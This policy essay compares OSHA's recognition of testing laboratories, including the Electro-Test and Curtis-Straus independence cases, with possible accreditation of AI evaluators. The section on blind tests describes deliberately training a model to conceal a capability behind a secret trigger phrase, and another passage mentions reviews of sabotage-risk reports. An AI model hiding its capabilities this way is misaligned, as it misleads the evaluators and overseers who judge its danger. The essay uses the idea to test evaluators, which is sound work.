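Another 29 applications were waiting in June 2012, and 12 of them had been waiting for between five and ten years. Most of those were renewals. A laboratory that applies for renewal on time keeps its recognition until OSHA decides, so the delay did little harm to those laboratories but more to everyone else. One laboratory kept its recognition for eight years while OSHA considered its renewal application, which OSHA then rejected.

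The assessments were not especially slow. OSHA estimated that its staff spent the equivalent of about two and a half months actively working on a first application. An applicant had 30 days to complete its application, another 30 to fix its documents and 90 to answer the report of findings, and the public then had 30 days to comment. Using all of that time would add six months, for a total of less than nine. Applicants often take longer, and the three that GAO looked at closely spent between six and eleven months on revisions. But applications spent much of the remaining time in a queue. One applicant asked for an update several months after applying and learned that nobody had opened its file.

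OSHA had four people running the program, two senior engineers and two junior staff, plus a director who arrived in August 2012. They reviewed applications, investigated complaints, answered trade questions from other agencies and were supposed to audit about 120 sites around the world. OSHA moved one of the senior engineers mostly onto applications, which left less time for audits. OSHA wanted to hire more engineers but had trouble finding senior ones.

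The shortage of staff may also have affected the quality of OSHA's decisions. The person who first reviewed an application often made the final recommendation too, with no second engineer to check the work. Managers and lawyers reviewed the decisions, but the lawyers checked only the legal issues. The delays also hurt applicants. One laboratory hired specialists for the new work it had applied to do and lost them while it waited.

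Some of the delay was due to unclear instructions. OSHA asked for more detail than other programs did, particularly about how laboratories planned to carry out their tests, and applicants often learned this only after they had applied. OSHA said it needed the detail to judge whether staff knew how to do the tests, which seems a good reason both to ask for it and to tell applicants in advance. The Inspector General had found a different problem in the ED&D case, where OSHA kept an incomplete application open although its own procedures required it to close the file. Keeping the file open for years didn't help the company, and it took up time that OSHA's staff could have given to stronger applicants.

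GAO told the department to rethink the process, and later closed all its recommendations as implemented. According to GAO's follow-up, OSHA reported that it had cut the average processing time from more than 48 months to less than 12. The office director, an engineer with 20 years' experience with the program, now reviewed every decision independently, and a new database tracked where applications were delayed.

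The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted for everyone. JET applied on August 7, 2018. OSHA's assessors visited its sites in Tokyo and Fukushima in May 2024, and OSHA published its preliminary finding in April 2025. Recognition took effect on July 24, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Japan's JET Lab Joins OSHA's Official Safety-Testing Club* (2025), nearly seven years after the application. Pandemic travel restrictions may account for part of the wait, and JET dropped one of its three proposed sites, but it sought recognition for only one test standard.

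Established laboratories also face long waits. Intertek applied in October 2023 to add standards for e-bikes and other small electric vehicles. PolicyRisk's *Intertek Seeks Broader OSHA Safety Testing Recognition Role* shows that OSHA was still taking comments on the request in May 2025, 19 months later. OSHA's old target for an expansion was six to eight months. These two cases show that an applicant cannot count on an answer within a year, though they are too few to establish an average.

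### What competence means for an AI evaluator

An agency that assessed AI evaluators could copy much of OSHA's procedure. It could ask for written methods and résumés, choose past evaluations to review from a complete list, and read the records of what the evaluator typed and what the model did. It could also insist on knowing the root cause of an error. If an evaluator missed a capability that users found a week after release, the agency could ask whether the evaluator ran out of time, used the wrong tools or never thought to test for it.

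But an evaluator's staff have to exercise more judgment than an engineer following UL 1741, so the agency would need to test their skill as well as the evaluator's system. The most important skill is elicitation, getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. Staff who are poor at it may conclude that a dangerous model is safe, and their report may still look professional. The agency could gauge someone's experience from the number of evaluations they have completed, but it would learn little from that number about what those evaluations missed.

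Evaluators also need experts in the danger they are testing for. A programmer can tell whether a model has broken into a test network, because the network records it. But it takes a virologist, probably one with laboratory experience in growing viruses, to judge whether a model's advice on growing one would work. An evaluator that excels at cybersecurity may have no biologists, which is a good argument for recognizing AI testers for a stated scope, as OSHA does with laboratories.

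The agency should assess computer security much more strictly than OSHA does, and could hire contractors to try to break into an evaluator's systems. An AI evaluator may have access to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and may keep working attack code in its records. A break-in at a power supply laboratory would expose some trade secrets, but one at an AI evaluator could give criminals the capability that the evaluator was hired to measure.

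Access to the model is harder to fit into an assessment of competence, because the developer controls that access. A manufacturer that wants a certificate sends the laboratory its power supplies. A developer can give an evaluator only two days with a model, or withhold the version without safeguards, and even capable staff will then produce a weak evaluation. An agency could not fairly refuse to recognize an evaluator because a developer limited its access, but it could require evaluators to set out in writing the minimum access they need for each kind of conclusion, and check their files to see whether they followed that rule.

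### Calibration and blind tests

Calibration has a fairly close counterpart in AI testing. Before each evaluation, an evaluator could run its tasks on a reference model whose score it already knows. If the reference model scores much lower than before, something is probably wrong with the evaluator's software. The reference should be a model whose files anyone can download and keep, since a developer can change or retire a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

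This would show that the equipment works, but not that the staff know how to use it. To check the staff's skill, an agency could borrow from proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and an organizer compares their results. The AI version would use models whose properties the agency knows but the evaluator does not.

The agency could take an existing model, train it to do an unusual task well, and then train it to fail at that task unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The agency would not train a second copy of the original model on the task. The evaluator would receive both models, without labels, and report which one can do the task. The task could be harmless, such as writing programs in an invented computer language, so the agency would not have to build anything dangerous.

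Suppose the agency sends an evaluator ten models and tosses a coin to decide whether each one has a hidden capability. An evaluator who guessed would have about a 5.5 percent chance of getting eight or more right, and about a 1.1 percent chance of nine or more. A pass mark of nine would therefore exclude nearly all guessers. Some of the models must lack the capability, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by declaring every model dangerous.

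The agency could use other blind tests to check other skills. One would send the same model twice under different names to see whether the evaluator reaches the same result. Another would give several evaluators the same records, some of which show the model cheating, and ask them to score the records. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from different ways of scoring the same runs, and the second test would expose that kind of disagreement before a real decision depended on it.

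A deliberately hidden capability may be easier or harder to find than one that is simply hard to elicit. Passing a blind test would therefore be only modest evidence that an evaluator can handle a new frontier model. Evaluators would also learn how the agency hides capabilities, so it would need new methods for every round and staff skilled enough to invent them. Even so, a blind test can expose an evaluator with excellent paperwork but poor elicitation, which OSHA's document review and short visit would probably not do. An agency should require a blind test as well as a document review and visit.

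### Keeping up with the models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands about seven times during a twelve-month application and around fifty times during one as long as JET's. OSHA's minimum comment period alone would take up more than half of the seven weeks.

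The comparison is a little unfair to OSHA. Recognition applies to the evaluator, and a team that was good at testing for hacking ability in January is likely to be good at it in March, whichever model is leading. The team's method does go out of date, because new models may complete all the tasks or use tools that the evaluator's software doesn't support. A notification procedure like OSHA's would solve that problem.

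A five-year term is still too long for AI. An evaluator could lose its best staff in a month, and the techniques that earned it recognition might be useless within a year. A two-year term with a blind test every six months would be more sensible. To keep decisions quick, the agency could set a deadline of, say, 90 days from a complete application and publish how often it meets it. Provisional recognition for a narrow scope would also help while an application is pending, although OSHA's rule doesn't allow this.

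The agency would need enough people to do all this. CAISI is the obvious candidate in the federal government because its staff already test frontier models and could recognize a weak evaluation. But assessing evaluators would take them away from testing, just as applications took OSHA's engineer away from audits. CAISI would need a separate team, and to hire one it would have to compete with developers that can pay far more.

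Outside contractors could fill some of the gaps, as OSHA's rule permits, though many of the best-qualified people work for developers or for rival evaluators. Fees could pay for some of the assessments. But if the agency charged its full costs, a nonprofit such as METR would pay the same as a large commercial laboratory that can spread the expense over many more customers. Congress could avoid this by funding the assessments itself, at least while there are only a handful of evaluators.

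## How OSHA judges a laboratory's independence

OSHA judges a laboratory's independence separately from its competence, under section 1910.7(b)(3) of its regulations, because a competent laboratory can still have a conflict of interest. If the maker of our industrial power supply bought the laboratory that tests it, the engineers would be just as competent, but they would have a new reason to pass their owner's product and perhaps to fail a competitor's.

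Under that paragraph, a laboratory must be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors of the equipment it tests, and of employers who must use tested equipment. The rule covers employers because they could also gain from a lenient laboratory. For example, a company with hundreds of factories would save a lot of money if a laboratory it owned approved the cheap power supplies it had already installed.

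The most common tie between manufacturers and laboratories is the fee manufacturers pay to have their products tested. A laboratory known for strictness may lose business, whoever owns it. If OSHA treated ordinary testing fees as a breach of independence, it would have to disqualify almost every NRTL, so its policies have focused on ownership, investment and personal connections.

OSHA limits what a laboratory can do for a paying customer. When a power supply fails a test, the laboratory may explain which requirement it failed, but OSHA bars the laboratory from redesigning the product in both its 1999 and 2019 manuals. Otherwise, an engineer who suggested a new insulation layout would end up testing her own idea.

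OSHA's independence rule mainly protects the decision to certify, and OSHA is less strict about who takes the measurements. Under the 2019 manual, a laboratory may accept test data from organizations that are not independent, including a manufacturer's own test department. The laboratory must check the outside testers' technical competence, repeat the check at least once a year, and have its own staff review the results.

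### The 1999 presumption

When OSHA set up the program, it wanted other laboratories to follow the example of UL and Factory Mutual, neither of which had ties to the manufacturers whose equipment it certified. An application guide in use in 1992 ruled out ownership by manufacturers or suppliers of the products a laboratory would test.

OSHA wrote a fuller policy into its 1999 manual. A laboratory had to be free from "commercial, financial and other pressures" that could compromise its results. OSHA presumed that such pressures existed if the laboratory had a "substantial" relationship with a supplier (a manufacturer or vendor) or a major user of products that need certification. It gave five examples:

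1. The laboratory is itself a supplier or major user, or belongs to the same organization as one.
2. The laboratory significantly finances or invests in a supplier or major user, or sells it product design or similar services.
3. A supplier or major user, or a major owner of one, owns more than 2 percent of the laboratory.
4. A supplier or major user, or a major owner of one, provides significant financing to the laboratory.
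5. Someone in a substantial position at the laboratory has a significant financial interest in a supplier or major user, or serves as a director or key employee there.

The 2 percent threshold was easy to apply. If a laboratory had a million shares, a power supply manufacturer could own up to 20,000 of them without raising the presumption. Because the threshold also applied to a supplier's major owners, an investment firm could raise the presumption against a laboratory by owning large stakes in both the laboratory and a manufacturer.

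A laboratory could rebut the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than OSHA applied to the rest of its application. OSHA gave a practical reason for this strictness in *Electrical Reliability Services, Inc. (ERS) (Formerly Electro-Test, Inc.); Application for Renewal* (2007), saying that it could not analyze a laboratory's ownership and finances in depth. It could read an ownership percentage off a share register, but it could not know what a parent company's executives told a laboratory's managers in private.

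If the laboratory failed to rebut the presumption, OSHA could still recognize it with conditions, such as limits on whose products or which types of product it could certify. In 2007 OSHA read this power narrowly. A condition had to effectively eliminate the pressure, which OSHA thought possible only in rare cases where the pressure was already minimal. OSHA also had to be able to check that the laboratory was complying with the condition.

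### Electro-Test and Emerson

The 2007 notice concerned Electro-Test, a California laboratory that applied in 1992 to certify industrial control equipment. When OSHA made its preliminary finding in June 1995, it counted the laboratory's own statement of independence among the evidence in the laboratory's favor. OSHA did not know that Emerson Electric was buying the company.

Emerson is a global manufacturer of electrical equipment and had more than 270 manufacturing locations at the time of the notice. It completed its purchase of Electro-Test on October 4, 1995, and OSHA published its decision to recognize the laboratory two days later. Electro-Test reported the sale in a letter dated October 16. Its new board had two members, one who worked for Emerson and one for another Emerson subsidiary.

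In April 2000, after Electro-Test had applied for renewal, OSHA first told the laboratory that it did not meet the independence policy. Electro-Test responded by promising not to knowingly certify products for other Emerson companies. It later changed its board, but one new member ran another Emerson subsidiary, and a second was the board's former chairman, who had retired from Emerson.

OSHA rejected the promise partly because it left Emerson in control of the laboratory. The promise also seemed to cover only finished products, so Electro-Test might still have certified another company's control panel with Emerson parts inside. Emerson made so many products, and bought and sold companies so often, that OSHA doubted the laboratory could enforce its own policy. OSHA also thought it would be virtually impossible for the agency to check compliance.

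OSHA's *Electrical Reliability Services, Inc. (Formerly Electro-Test, Inc.); Denial of Renewal of Recognition* (2008) ended the laboratory's recognition. From June 23, 2008, OSHA no longer accepted its certifications. According to OSHA's *Organizations No Longer Recognized*, Electro-Test had been an NRTL since October 6, 1995, so Emerson owned it for all of its nearly thirteen years in the program.

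In its preliminary finding, OSHA stressed that it was not judging Electro-Test's technical ability. The outcome is hard to defend, because OSHA either left workers exposed to a danger from Emerson's ownership for more than twelve years or shut out a working laboratory for little benefit.

### Conditions OSHA thought it could check

OSHA had been more accommodating when the tie was small. In *Curtis-Straus LLC* (2014), the agency reviewed four cases in which it had recognized a laboratory but imposed restrictions on it.

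| Year | Laboratory | Tie that concerned OSHA | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Wyle Laboratories | A division of the same organization made cabinets for electronics | No certification of equipment that uses the division's cabinets |
| 1998 | National Technical Systems | The laboratory might sell design services to manufacturers | No certification for clients that buy such services |
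| 2001 | Intertek | Its parent bought a small maker of laboratory test equipment | No testing for that company or any other affiliated manufacturer |
| 2011 | TUV Rheinland PTL | A part owner took stakes in companies that commercialize new technologies | No testing for any company in which the part owner holds more than 2 percent |

OSHA imposed two of these restrictions as precautions. It had no evidence that National Technical Systems was selling design services to manufacturers. It also found no actual pressure on TUV Rheinland PTL, but still required the laboratory's part owner to report its holdings every year.

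The Wyle and Intertek cases were manageable because each involved a single type of product. An assessor can check whether Wyle broke its condition by looking in the files for one company's cabinets. To check Electro-Test, an assessor would have had to look for anything made by any of Emerson's divisions.

### Curtis-Straus gets a new owner

Curtis-Straus, the Massachusetts laboratory that had won recognition in 2000, applied for renewal in June 2004, eleven months before its first term ended. In May 2005, a subsidiary of Bureau Veritas, an international testing and inspection group, bought the laboratory. Wendel, a French investment company, owned Bureau Veritas and a large part of Legrand, a French manufacturer of electrical products.

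The 1999 policy covered major owners of suppliers, and Wendel was a major owner of Legrand, so the policy applied even though Legrand owned no part of Curtis-Straus. In April 2007 OSHA wrote to Curtis-Straus that the laboratory appeared not to meet the policy, and asked for clear and convincing evidence that Legrand posed no problem.

Curtis-Straus pointed to its own record of integrity and that of Bureau Veritas, and described its connection to Legrand as remote. It also offered what it called firewalls, including independent auditors, a board separate from those of some other companies in the group, and a Compliance Committee to keep affiliates from pressuring staff. Some people held senior positions at more than one of Wendel, Bureau Veritas and Legrand, but Curtis-Straus saw no reason to believe they would organize "a complex international conspiracy" against it.

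OSHA also worried about conflicts of interest that involved no conspiracy. In August 2008 it asked how Curtis-Straus would keep track of companies Wendel bought in the future, and how the laboratory could guarantee it would not certify products from Legrand or Legrand's competitors. The laboratory replied in February 2009 that it had procedures for identifying Wendel's public subsidiaries. If it tested a subsidiary's product, additional people would witness the tests and review the data. The laboratory would also add independent directors to its board, though Wendel, Bureau Veritas and Legrand would continue to share directors.

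OSHA made a negative finding in January 2010, saying it had neither the resources nor the expertise to monitor all the acquisitions, products and operations of Wendel and Legrand. Curtis-Straus sent a revised application that October and offered to limit itself temporarily to existing clients and products. OSHA published a preliminary decision to deny renewal in October 2011.

By then Wendel had cut its share of Legrand from 32 percent to about 11 percent, but it still owned about 58 percent of Curtis-Straus through intermediate companies. OSHA's main argument was that a majority owner has control because it can replace a laboratory's managers, change its policies or sell it, even if it normally leaves the daily work alone. Wendel also stated on its website that it took an active part in the strategic decisions of the companies it invested in.

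Wendel then sold the rest of its Legrand shares, finishing in June 2013. The sale removed the conflict that had started the case, but it didn't satisfy OSHA. Wendel owned 98.1 percent of Mecatherm, which made industrial ovens and freezers for bakeries, and 28.4 percent of exceet, an electronics manufacturer. Their products would also need NRTL approval for use in American workplaces, and Wendel could buy more such companies at any time.

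A director of the Bureau Veritas subsidiary that owned the laboratory commented that Curtis-Straus had not certified anything for Legrand or any other company Wendel owned. OSHA answered that he mostly repeated arguments it had already rejected. OSHA did not identify any product that Curtis-Straus had wrongly passed or failed. It based its case on what Wendel had the power to do, as one would expect under a rule about independence. A rule that required proof of a biased test would usually apply only after a dangerous product had reached a factory.

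OSHA renewed Curtis-Straus's recognition in April 2014, almost ten years after the laboratory applied. Its first term was due to end in May 2005, but its recognition continued because it had applied on time. It therefore certified products for American workplaces for nearly nine years without a decision on its renewal. In the 2014 notice, OSHA called independence "in many ways, the cornerstone of the NRTL Program," but it had not acted with the urgency that this implies.

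### What Curtis-Straus had to agree to

The laboratory ended the deadlock by offering to pay an outside contractor to monitor its clients' mergers and acquisitions. OSHA accepted the offer in 2014 and added a much more detailed set of conditions.

Suppose Curtis-Straus receives our power supply for testing. The monitor must check whether Wendel or one of its subsidiaries makes, distributes, sells or uses the power supply or any component in it. If the power supply fails the test, the monitor must also check whether a Wendel company makes, distributes, sells or uses a competing product, because the failure might then benefit Wendel. If either is true, the monitor must send OSHA a report within ten days.

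OSHA counts a company as a Wendel subsidiary if Wendel has a net ownership interest of more than 2 percent:

Net ownership = Wendel's share of an intermediate company × that company's share of the subsidiary

In OSHA's example, if Wendel owns 50 percent of a company that owns 10 percent of another, Wendel's net interest in the second company is 5 percent, so the second company counts. If the first company owns only 2 percent of the second, Wendel's net interest is 1 percent and the second company doesn't count. OSHA applied the threshold separately to the companies between Wendel and Curtis-Straus. If Bureau Veritas owned 3 percent of a capacitor manufacturer, Wendel's net interest would be about 1.5 percent, but the manufacturer would still count because Bureau Veritas's own interest would be 3 percent.

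OSHA must approve the monitor, which has to do its own research on most of these questions and tell OSHA immediately if its findings differ from what the laboratory has supplied. Every December, the monitor lists the components in each certified product, along with their manufacturers and sellers. It also lists the directors of Wendel, Bureau Veritas and the laboratory.

OSHA also imposed these conditions on Curtis-Straus:

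- **Information.** The laboratory must send OSHA and the monitor a yearly list of its clients, their products, and the Wendel subsidiaries it knows of. It must report new clients and failed products within 30 days.
- **Directors.** Neither Curtis-Straus nor the Bureau Veritas subsidiary above it may share directors with Wendel, Bureau Veritas or any other Wendel subsidiary.
- **Firewalls.** The laboratory must keep every safeguard it had described while seeking renewal, including the Compliance Committee and outside audits, and send the audit results to OSHA and the monitor.
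- **Changes.** The laboratory must tell OSHA in writing, as soon as possible, about any change in ownership, facilities or key staff, or any major change in its operations.

If the monitor finds a conflict, OSHA decides whether to narrow the laboratory's scope or revoke its recognition. If OSHA proposes to narrow the scope, the laboratory has ten days to object and another 30 to explain why.

### The arguments over the renewal

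Several of the eight comments on OSHA's 2011 proposal asked the agency to consider every condition it had authority to impose before refusing to renew a laboratory's recognition. Curtis-Straus and another commenter also raised the economic harm of a denial. OSHA refused to consider that harm, because a laboratory under improper pressure could approve equipment that electrocutes someone.

Curtis-Straus argued that OSHA should treat it like Intertek and the other laboratories that had received conditions. OSHA had rejected this argument in 2011 because Wendel's companies were too numerous to track, but in 2014 it decided that the monitor made the cases similar enough. The laboratory also asked why OSHA considered its ownership more complex than UL's, and whether UL's purchase of an engineering advisory firm had raised any concerns about independence. OSHA replied that Curtis-Straus had not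 clearly explained why the comparison was relevant. That was a weak answer, since the 1999 policy listed selling design services as a substantial relationship.

Curtis-Straus had offered, as an alternative to the monitor, to hand certification decisions to an independent board and let OSHA choose one member. OSHA considered it inappropriate for its representative to sit on the board. Apart from the ethical problems, this would have involved the agency directly in certifying products, which the program leaves to private laboratories.

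Electro-Test's case is the hardest to reconcile with the renewal. OSHA said the difference was the monitor, which allowed the agency to oversee Wendel with its existing resources. If so, Electro-Test might have kept its recognition by offering to pay for one. OSHA could also have emphasized that Emerson was itself a huge manufacturer, while Wendel only invested in manufacturers. But Wendel owned nearly all of Mecatherm, so that distinction isn't very strong.

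The monitor also has a conflict of interest. Curtis-Straus chooses and pays it, much as a manufacturer chooses and pays a laboratory, and may replace a monitor that finds many problems. OSHA's power to approve the choice helps, as does the requirement to do independent research. But OSHA's small NRTL staff still has to read the reports, including a yearly list of every component in every product the laboratory certifies.

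OSHA's conclusion was also hard to follow. In the same notice, it found that Curtis-Straus met the requirement to be "completely independent" and that the laboratory was "still not free of the commercial, financial, and other pressures" that could compromise its results. In 2007 OSHA had insisted that conditions must eliminate the pressure, but its 2014 conditions mostly help it find out when the pressure might matter. This was a sensible compromise that let OSHA watch the laboratory more closely, but Wendel still controlled the laboratory.

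### From independence to impartiality

In October 2019, OSHA cancelled the 1999 manual, including its presumption of pressure and 2 percent threshold. The regulation still requires complete independence, but under the new manual OSHA asks whether a laboratory can manage risks to its impartiality, meaning its objectivity in testing and certifying.

The laboratory must have procedures for continually identifying risks to its impartiality, and it must document how it decides whether an activity or relationship is a risk. It then describes each risk and how it will eliminate or control that risk. If a risk remains, the controls must be good enough that the risk would not undermine "the confidence of a reasonable person" in the laboratory's impartiality. The laboratory must also consider the risks listed in ISO/IEC 17065 and meet that standard's general requirements.

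If a power supply manufacturer had bought 5 percent of a laboratory before 2019, OSHA would have presumed that the laboratory was under pressure unless it provided clear and convincing evidence otherwise. Now the laboratory records such a purchase as a risk and proposes controls, such as keeping the manufacturer's executives off its board and declining to test power supplies from the manufacturer or its competitors. OSHA then has to judge whether a reasonable person would trust the laboratory.

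OSHA described this shift in the manual's summary of changes but gave no reasons for it. One likely reason is the manual's wider move to ISO standards, since a policy built on controlling risks fits them better than a fixed ownership limit does. OSHA's experience with Curtis-Straus probably mattered too. The agency had spent years trying to apply the presumption to a complicated group of companies and ended up accepting controls anyway.

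The timing supports this explanation. A draft existed by August 2014, four months after the Curtis-Straus renewal. In 2016 OSHA issued a later draft that contained the new independence policy. That draft was in the name of David Michaels, the Assistant Secretary who had authorized the renewal. The policy took effect in 2019, under a new administration, with few changes.

Orgalime (2016), a federation representing European manufacturers, called the 2016 draft clearer than the 2014 one. It wanted the United States and the European Union to eventually accept each other's test reports and certifications, and it asked OSHA to consider a single mark for all NRTLs.

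OSHA made a similar change to its rules on laboratory sites. Under the 1999 manual, a laboratory had to wholly own the sites it used for certification or have them within its own organization. Since 2019, it has only had to control a site's administration and operations. OSHA later explained that most sites in one of its former programs could not become recognized sites under the earlier definition because the laboratories did not own them.

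### Whether the new policy fits the word "completely"

OSHA has never read the independence requirement literally. Even under the 1999 policy, it allowed a manufacturer's stake of up to 2 percent and granted exceptions to laboratories with larger ties. A literal reading would also be impractical for a publicly traded company such as UL Solutions, because an investment fund can buy shares in both UL Solutions and manufacturers without asking any of them.

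The regulation requires independence from manufacturers of equipment "being tested," so a laboratory could argue that it complies if it refuses to test its owner's products. Under that reading, a power supply manufacturer could own a laboratory that tested only its competitors' power supplies. The laboratory would have a reason to fail them, which is why OSHA told Curtis-Straus's monitor to look at failed products as well as approved ones.

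A stronger objection to the 2019 policy is based on the next paragraph of the regulation, (b)(4), which already requires a laboratory to have effective procedures for producing objective findings. If good procedures also satisfy (b)(3), the requirement of complete independence adds very little. OSHA presumably meant that requirement to add something when it wrote the rule in 1988, and the plainest interpretation is that it wanted laboratories without significant ties to manufacturers, however well the laboratories managed those ties.

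The new policy is therefore a poor fit for the regulation, although it may be reasonable in itself. OSHA changed the meaning of (b)(3) through a manual instead of amending it to require impartiality, which leaves a laboratory or competitor unsure how close a tie OSHA would allow. For example, OSHA concluded in 2008 that a reasonable person would not trust a laboratory that belonged entirely to Emerson, even if it never tested Emerson's products, but it has since withdrawn the policy behind that conclusion.

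The change also gives more responsibility to the laboratory, which is the party under pressure. Under the old policy, an assessor could start from a fact that the laboratory could not argue away. Now the laboratory writes its own list of risks, and an owner who wants favorable results could influence what goes on it. An assessor may notice if the list omits a shareholder, but it is harder to notice if it omits a phone call from the owner.

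That policy had its own faults. Under it, OSHA presumed that a 3 percent shareholder threatened a laboratory's independence until the laboratory proved otherwise, and OSHA took years to apply the policy to the cases that mattered most. A limit on share ownership also does not cover other ties, such as an AI evaluator's dependence on developers for access to their models.

OSHA should have kept a numerical ownership threshold to trigger closer scrutiny. For small or indirect stakes, the laboratory's own controls are probably enough. If a manufacturer, or an investor with major holdings in manufacturers, owned more than, say, 10 percent of a laboratory, OSHA could appoint an outside monitor at the laboratory's expense. OSHA should still reject any laboratory majority-owned by a manufacturer of the products it certifies, because the owner can remove anyone who enforces the controls.

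## Whether AI evaluators would pass the same independence test

AI evaluators have financial and personal ties to developers, similar to those OSHA looks for between laboratories and manufacturers. They also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives developers a kind of influence that power supply manufacturers don't have over laboratories.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR would do well on the financial part of the test. Donations fund most of its work, and it says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71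 million in six months, so an evaluator can raise substantial funding without charging developers.

Developers have long given METR free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for using a model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement by METR that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had provided computing credits for its research. Tokens that METR uses to test the donor's own model are much like the free samples a manufacturer sends to a laboratory. But METR also uses tokens for its own research and engineering. That is closer to a subsidy, which a developer could withdraw after a harsh report. OSHA's 1999 policy counted "significant financing" from a supplier as a problem. Whether free tokens would count as significant financing depends on what METR would have to pay to replace them.

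That policy also covered financing from a supplier's major owners, so OSHA would have needed to know what METR's donors own. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence and point to its links with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't rule out money from their investors.

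Other evaluators do charge developers. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic as a client for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. OSHA would treat these as ordinary testing fees. Irregular, a commercial firm that has tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's models, raised $80 million in September 2025 in a round led by Redpoint Ventures and Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI. Under the 1999 policy, the size of Sequoia's stake in each company would matter. Sequoia almost certainly owns more than 2 percent of Irregular, because it was a lead investor in a small firm, but it may not own enough of OpenAI to count as a major owner.

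The consulting company Accenture has the closest commercial tie. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly for evaluations led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The joint business is probably a bigger problem than the fee, because if Accenture earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models, it would lose business if a report frightened those clients.

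On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. The conditions would allow an ordinary fee, as OSHA does, but Accenture seems to fail the one on other business.

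Evaluators and developers also recruit the same people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and had worked at OpenAI, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies, where pay has been rising steeply. Someone who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, and someone who has just left may still own its shares. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a cooling-off period for moves in either direction and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

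### One evaluator under both tests

Suppose an evaluator tests models for hacking ability and earns $10 million a year, 40 percent of it from one developer. An investment fund owns 3 percent of the evaluator and 8 percent of the developer. The evaluator's chief scientist used to work for the developer and still holds $600,000 of its shares.

Under OSHA's 1999 policy, the $4 million would not have raised a presumption of pressure if it paid only for testing. It would have raised one if some of the money paid for help in designing safeguards, because the policy covered design services. Oddly, the $4 million would probably also have raised the presumption if the developer had donated it as computing credits, since that would look like financing.

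The fund's 3 percent stake in the evaluator is above the 2 percent threshold, so the presumption would apply if the fund is a major owner of the developer. Its 8 percent stake in the developer might be enough, since OSHA proposed to deny Curtis-Straus's renewal when Wendel's share of Legrand had fallen to about 11 percent. However, Wendel also controlled the laboratory, whereas this fund does not control the evaluator. The chief scientist's shares would separately create the presumption if OSHA considered $600,000 a significant interest.

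The chief scientist could sell the shares, though that can be hard when the company is private. The fund is a bigger obstacle. OSHA told one laboratory, TUV Rheinland PTL, not to test for any company in which its part owner held more than 2 percent. The same condition would bar the evaluator from testing the developer and cost it 40 percent of its revenue.

The fund has a motive to interfere. If the developer is worth $500 billion and the evaluator $50 million, the fund's stakes are worth $40 billion and $1.5 million. A bad report that reduced the developer's value by just 0.01 percent would cost the fund $4 million, more than its stake in the evaluator is worth. But a 3 percent shareholder without a seat on the board has little power to change a report.

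Under the 2019 policy, the evaluator would have to document any "activity or relationship" that threatens its impartiality, which should include the 40 percent client. It would then propose controls for all three ties, and OSHA would decide whether a reasonable person would trust the result.

| Tie | 1999 policy | 2019 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of revenue from one developer | No presumption of pressure if the money pays only for testing | A risk that the evaluator must control |
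| Fund with 3% of the evaluator and 8% of the developer | Presumption of pressure if the fund is a major owner of the developer | Probably acceptable if the fund has no board seat and no early access to results |
| Chief scientist's shares in the developer | Presumption of pressure if the holding is significant | Probably acceptable if she sells, or takes no part in testing that developer |

The evaluator would probably fail the 1999 test unless the fund reduced its stake. It could pass the 2019 test, but only if it could show convincingly that its largest client doesn't influence its results. A contract could guarantee full payment whatever the result, but the evaluator's managers would still know that a harsh report might lose them the next contract. Only more clients or a different source of money would fix that. In this case, the 1999 test restricts the fund, which has little influence,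 but not the client, which has a lot.

### Using a developer's own results

An NRTL may accept test data from another laboratory if its own staff have reviewed the data, or it may send its engineers to watch the tests there, which OSHA calls witnessed testing. In both cases, OSHA requires a check of the outside laboratory against the technical requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 every year and whenever that laboratory takes on new kinds of tests. The NRTL must also make sure that the data came from that laboratory.

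AI evaluators often rely on data from developers. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, much of the evidence came from Anthropic, including capability scores, an alignment audit and observations of models already in use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by developers, calls this kind of review "confirmation" and distinguishes it from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders use their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing of the second kind.

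A reviewer who relies on a developer's data can still examine it critically, as a good NRTL engineer would examine a manufacturer's test data. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

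AI evaluation lacks the step before the review, in which the laboratory checks the people and equipment that produced the data. An agency could require an evaluator to rerun or watch a sample of the developer's tests before relying on the rest. The evaluator should also confirm that the developer tested the version it plans to release. The evaluator should repeat these checks for each major model, because a yearly check would be too infrequent for a developer that changes its testing software every few weeks. The same rule could cover tests that an evaluator runs on the developer's computers, since those tests resemble witnessed testing.

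Missing data are a harder problem. A test standard specifies which tests a power supply must pass, so an engineer will notice if the manufacturer's file has no insulation test. A reviewer of an AI risk report has no such list, and may never learn that the developer ran an alarming test and left it out.

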